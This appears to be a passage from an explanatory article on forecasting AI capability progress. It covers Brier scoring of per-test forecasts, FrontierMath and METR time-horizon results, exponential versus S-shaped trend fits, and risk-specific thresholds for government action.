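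Testers can prevent this by keeping the work fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute did so when it chose people's performance in 2025 as its standard. A fixed test may not match what workers do in 2035, but it measures the same thing each time.

### Forecasting level by level

The battery tests six occupations at five skill levels, which gives forecasters 30 smaller questions to answer instead of one. They can forecast when AI will pass each test, or what share of the 30 it will have passed by a given year.

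At the 60 percent pass mark, system A in the earlier example passes 20 of the tests and system B passes 18. Together they pass 24, because B passes the trainee accountancy test and the electricians' and teachers' tests that A fails. The forecasting question should therefore specify whether one system in one harness has to pass them all. Otherwise, one forecaster might predict 20 and another 24 even though they expect the same results.

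Suppose that Ines, a forecaster, takes each of the ten tests that A still fails and estimates the chance that, by the end of 2028, a single system will pass it as well as the 20 that A already passes. The table shows her forecasts and an invented outcome for each test. The last column is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Test | Ines's forecast | Passed by end of 2028? | Squared error |
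|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, level 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Nurse, level 4 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Nurse, level 5 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Electrician, level 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Electrician, level 3 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Electrician, level 4 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Electrician, level 5 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Teacher, level 3 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Teacher, level 4 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Teacher, level 5 | 40% | No | 0.16 |

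The average squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Ines scores 0.125. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Karl, who thinks progress will be slow and gives each test a 20 percent chance, scores 0.34.

Adding up the chances each forecaster gave shows how many more passes they expected. Ines expected 6.5 and Karl expected 2. The actual number was 5, so Ines was too optimistic by 1.5 passes and Karl was too pessimistic by 3.

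Suppose the only question is whether one system will pass all 30 tests by the end of 2028. Ines says 15 percent and Karl says 1 percent. No system does, so Karl gets the better score, even though he was further off about how much AI would improve.

That single question is also harder to answer. Ines's forecasts add up to 6.5 expected new passes whether or not the tests are related. But if the results were unrelated, the chance of passing all ten would be 0.7 percent. If AI always passed the tests in order, from the likeliest to the least likely, the chance would be 30 percent, the same as for the hardest test. Two people who agree about every test could therefore give very different dates for "human-level AI" because they disagree about how closely abilities are related.

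Forecasts of a date should assign probabilities to several years because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a forecast for one deadline can get a terrible score for a near miss. For example, if AI passes the level 4 teaching test in January 2029, a confident forecast that it would pass by the end of 2028 can score terribly despite being off by at most a month.

| Passed by the end of | Ines | Karl | Outcome |
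|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% | No |
| 2028 | 60% | 20% | No |
| 2029 | 90% | 30% | Yes |
| 2030 | 95% | 45% | Yes |

If the only deadline is the end of 2028, Ines's error is 0.36 and Karl's is 0.04. Averaged over all four years, her error is 0.10 and his is 0.21. The average reflects the fact that she was wrong by a few weeks.

### What FrontierMath showed, and when

When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. Later that month, it solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

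Researchers expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it has. In the 2023 survey, they predicted that AI would be able to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. They expected it to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Until then, the forecast included nothing that could have shown it was far too cautious.

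Forecasts of scores gave an earlier warning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, so he could see within about four months that he had been too cautious. By September 2026 it had reached 94 percent. (These figures are for the main test, not Tier 4.)

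Programming and longer tasks showed the same pattern. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The test changes its problems regularly, so scores on later sets could be lower.

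In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The same experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but if it kept doubling every seven months, it would do so in early 2027.

Not all forecasts underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent, though forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were too low. Most of these forecasters seem to have been junior AI professionals, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. They were also forecasting only about a year ahead. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected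 no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

He blames his errors partly on how he read rising scores. A test score tends to follow an S-shaped curve because it can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. If the odds of a correct answer double every three months, a score of 2 percent will rise to about 4 percent in the first three months. A forecaster who extends that rise in a straight line will soon make predictions that are far too low.

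| Months from the start | Straight line | Odds that double every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |
| 12 | 10% | 25% |
| 18 | 14% | 57% |
| 24 | 18% | 84% |
| 30 | 22% | 95% |

The two forecasts are almost the same after six months and 73 points apart after thirty.

A graded series can still mislead people who doubt that it measures what they care about. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 because he thought there might be a large gap between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

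A test can no longer track much progress once AI systems score near its maximum. However much better than Astra a model is, it can score at most 2.4 points higher on Tier 4. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test, which Epoch AI made from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The test has no human pass rate because nobody had solved the problems, and some may be far harder than others.

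To keep the record continuous when a new test replaces an old one, testers should run several models on both before the old one saturates, as Epoch AI does to link the benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. In the battery, a system passing level 4 in an occupation would be the designer's warning to lengthen the level 5 test or start on a level 6.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

Test scores follow an S-shape because the test has limits, so the shape can't show whether AI itself is slowing down. METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so its shape is better evidence. METR fits an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and found that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025.

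Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with the longest horizons count most. METR measures proportional errors, so a 50 percent error counts the same for a one-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't rigorous. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and offered no forecast of their own.

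Their simple curve does, however, predict a ceiling of about four hours. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which came in mid-2025, when the leading models had horizons of around two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon above four hours even at the low end of its wide uncertainty range.

A second model from Ge and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It treats AI's ability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-shaped curve. As the first levels off, the second takes over, and the total keeps growing quickly. They proved that a chain of such curves can look roughly exponential until the last one starts to level off. On this view, the trend lasts as long as each new breakthrough arrives in time to take over from the last, and forecasters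 can't tell from past scores whether the next one will.

Growth could also speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cited a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

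AI progress looks more gradual when measured on ordinary work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. They found mainly "rising tides", or gradual improvement across almost all tasks, rather than "crashing waves", or sudden jumps in ability on a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030, counting work as successful if it is minimally good enough.

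Measured as odds, FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose about 16 times as fast as these. AI may have improved faster at mathematics, but the mix of tasks could also explain part of the difference. If all the items on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a system from failing most of them to passing most, so progress can look sudden. If some items are trivial and others nearly impossible, the same gain moves the score only a little, and progress can look gradual.

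Forecasters can give each of several possible trends a probability and revise it as results come in. Suppose the leading system has a horizon of 10 hours. Seven months later, the leading system's horizon should be about 34 hours if horizons double every four months, 20 if they double every seven, and perhaps 12 if progress is levelling off. With measurements as uncertain as METR's, it would take results from several new models to tell these trends apart.

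### Separate thresholds for separate risks

A government doesn't need a date for AGI to prepare for particular dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a separate threshold for cybersecurity. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that shortly before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That finding can justify stronger protections against hacking whether or not Astra can teach a class or diagnose a faulty boiler.

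Reaching an intermediate level of capability can also change forecasts of what will follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a small study in which superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. They put it at 8 percent, rising to 18 percent if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A government that tracked the length of research projects AI could complete would therefore learn something about the risk of sudden acceleration years before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

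The threshold for action has to be lower than the dangerous level of capability, and faster progress requires a larger gap. Suppose new safeguards take a year to put in place, and a government wants them ready when AI can reliably complete a month of research, or about 160 working hours. If the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times that year, so work on the safeguards has to start when AI can complete 20-hour projects. If it doubles every seven months, the work can wait until AI can complete projects of about 49 hours.
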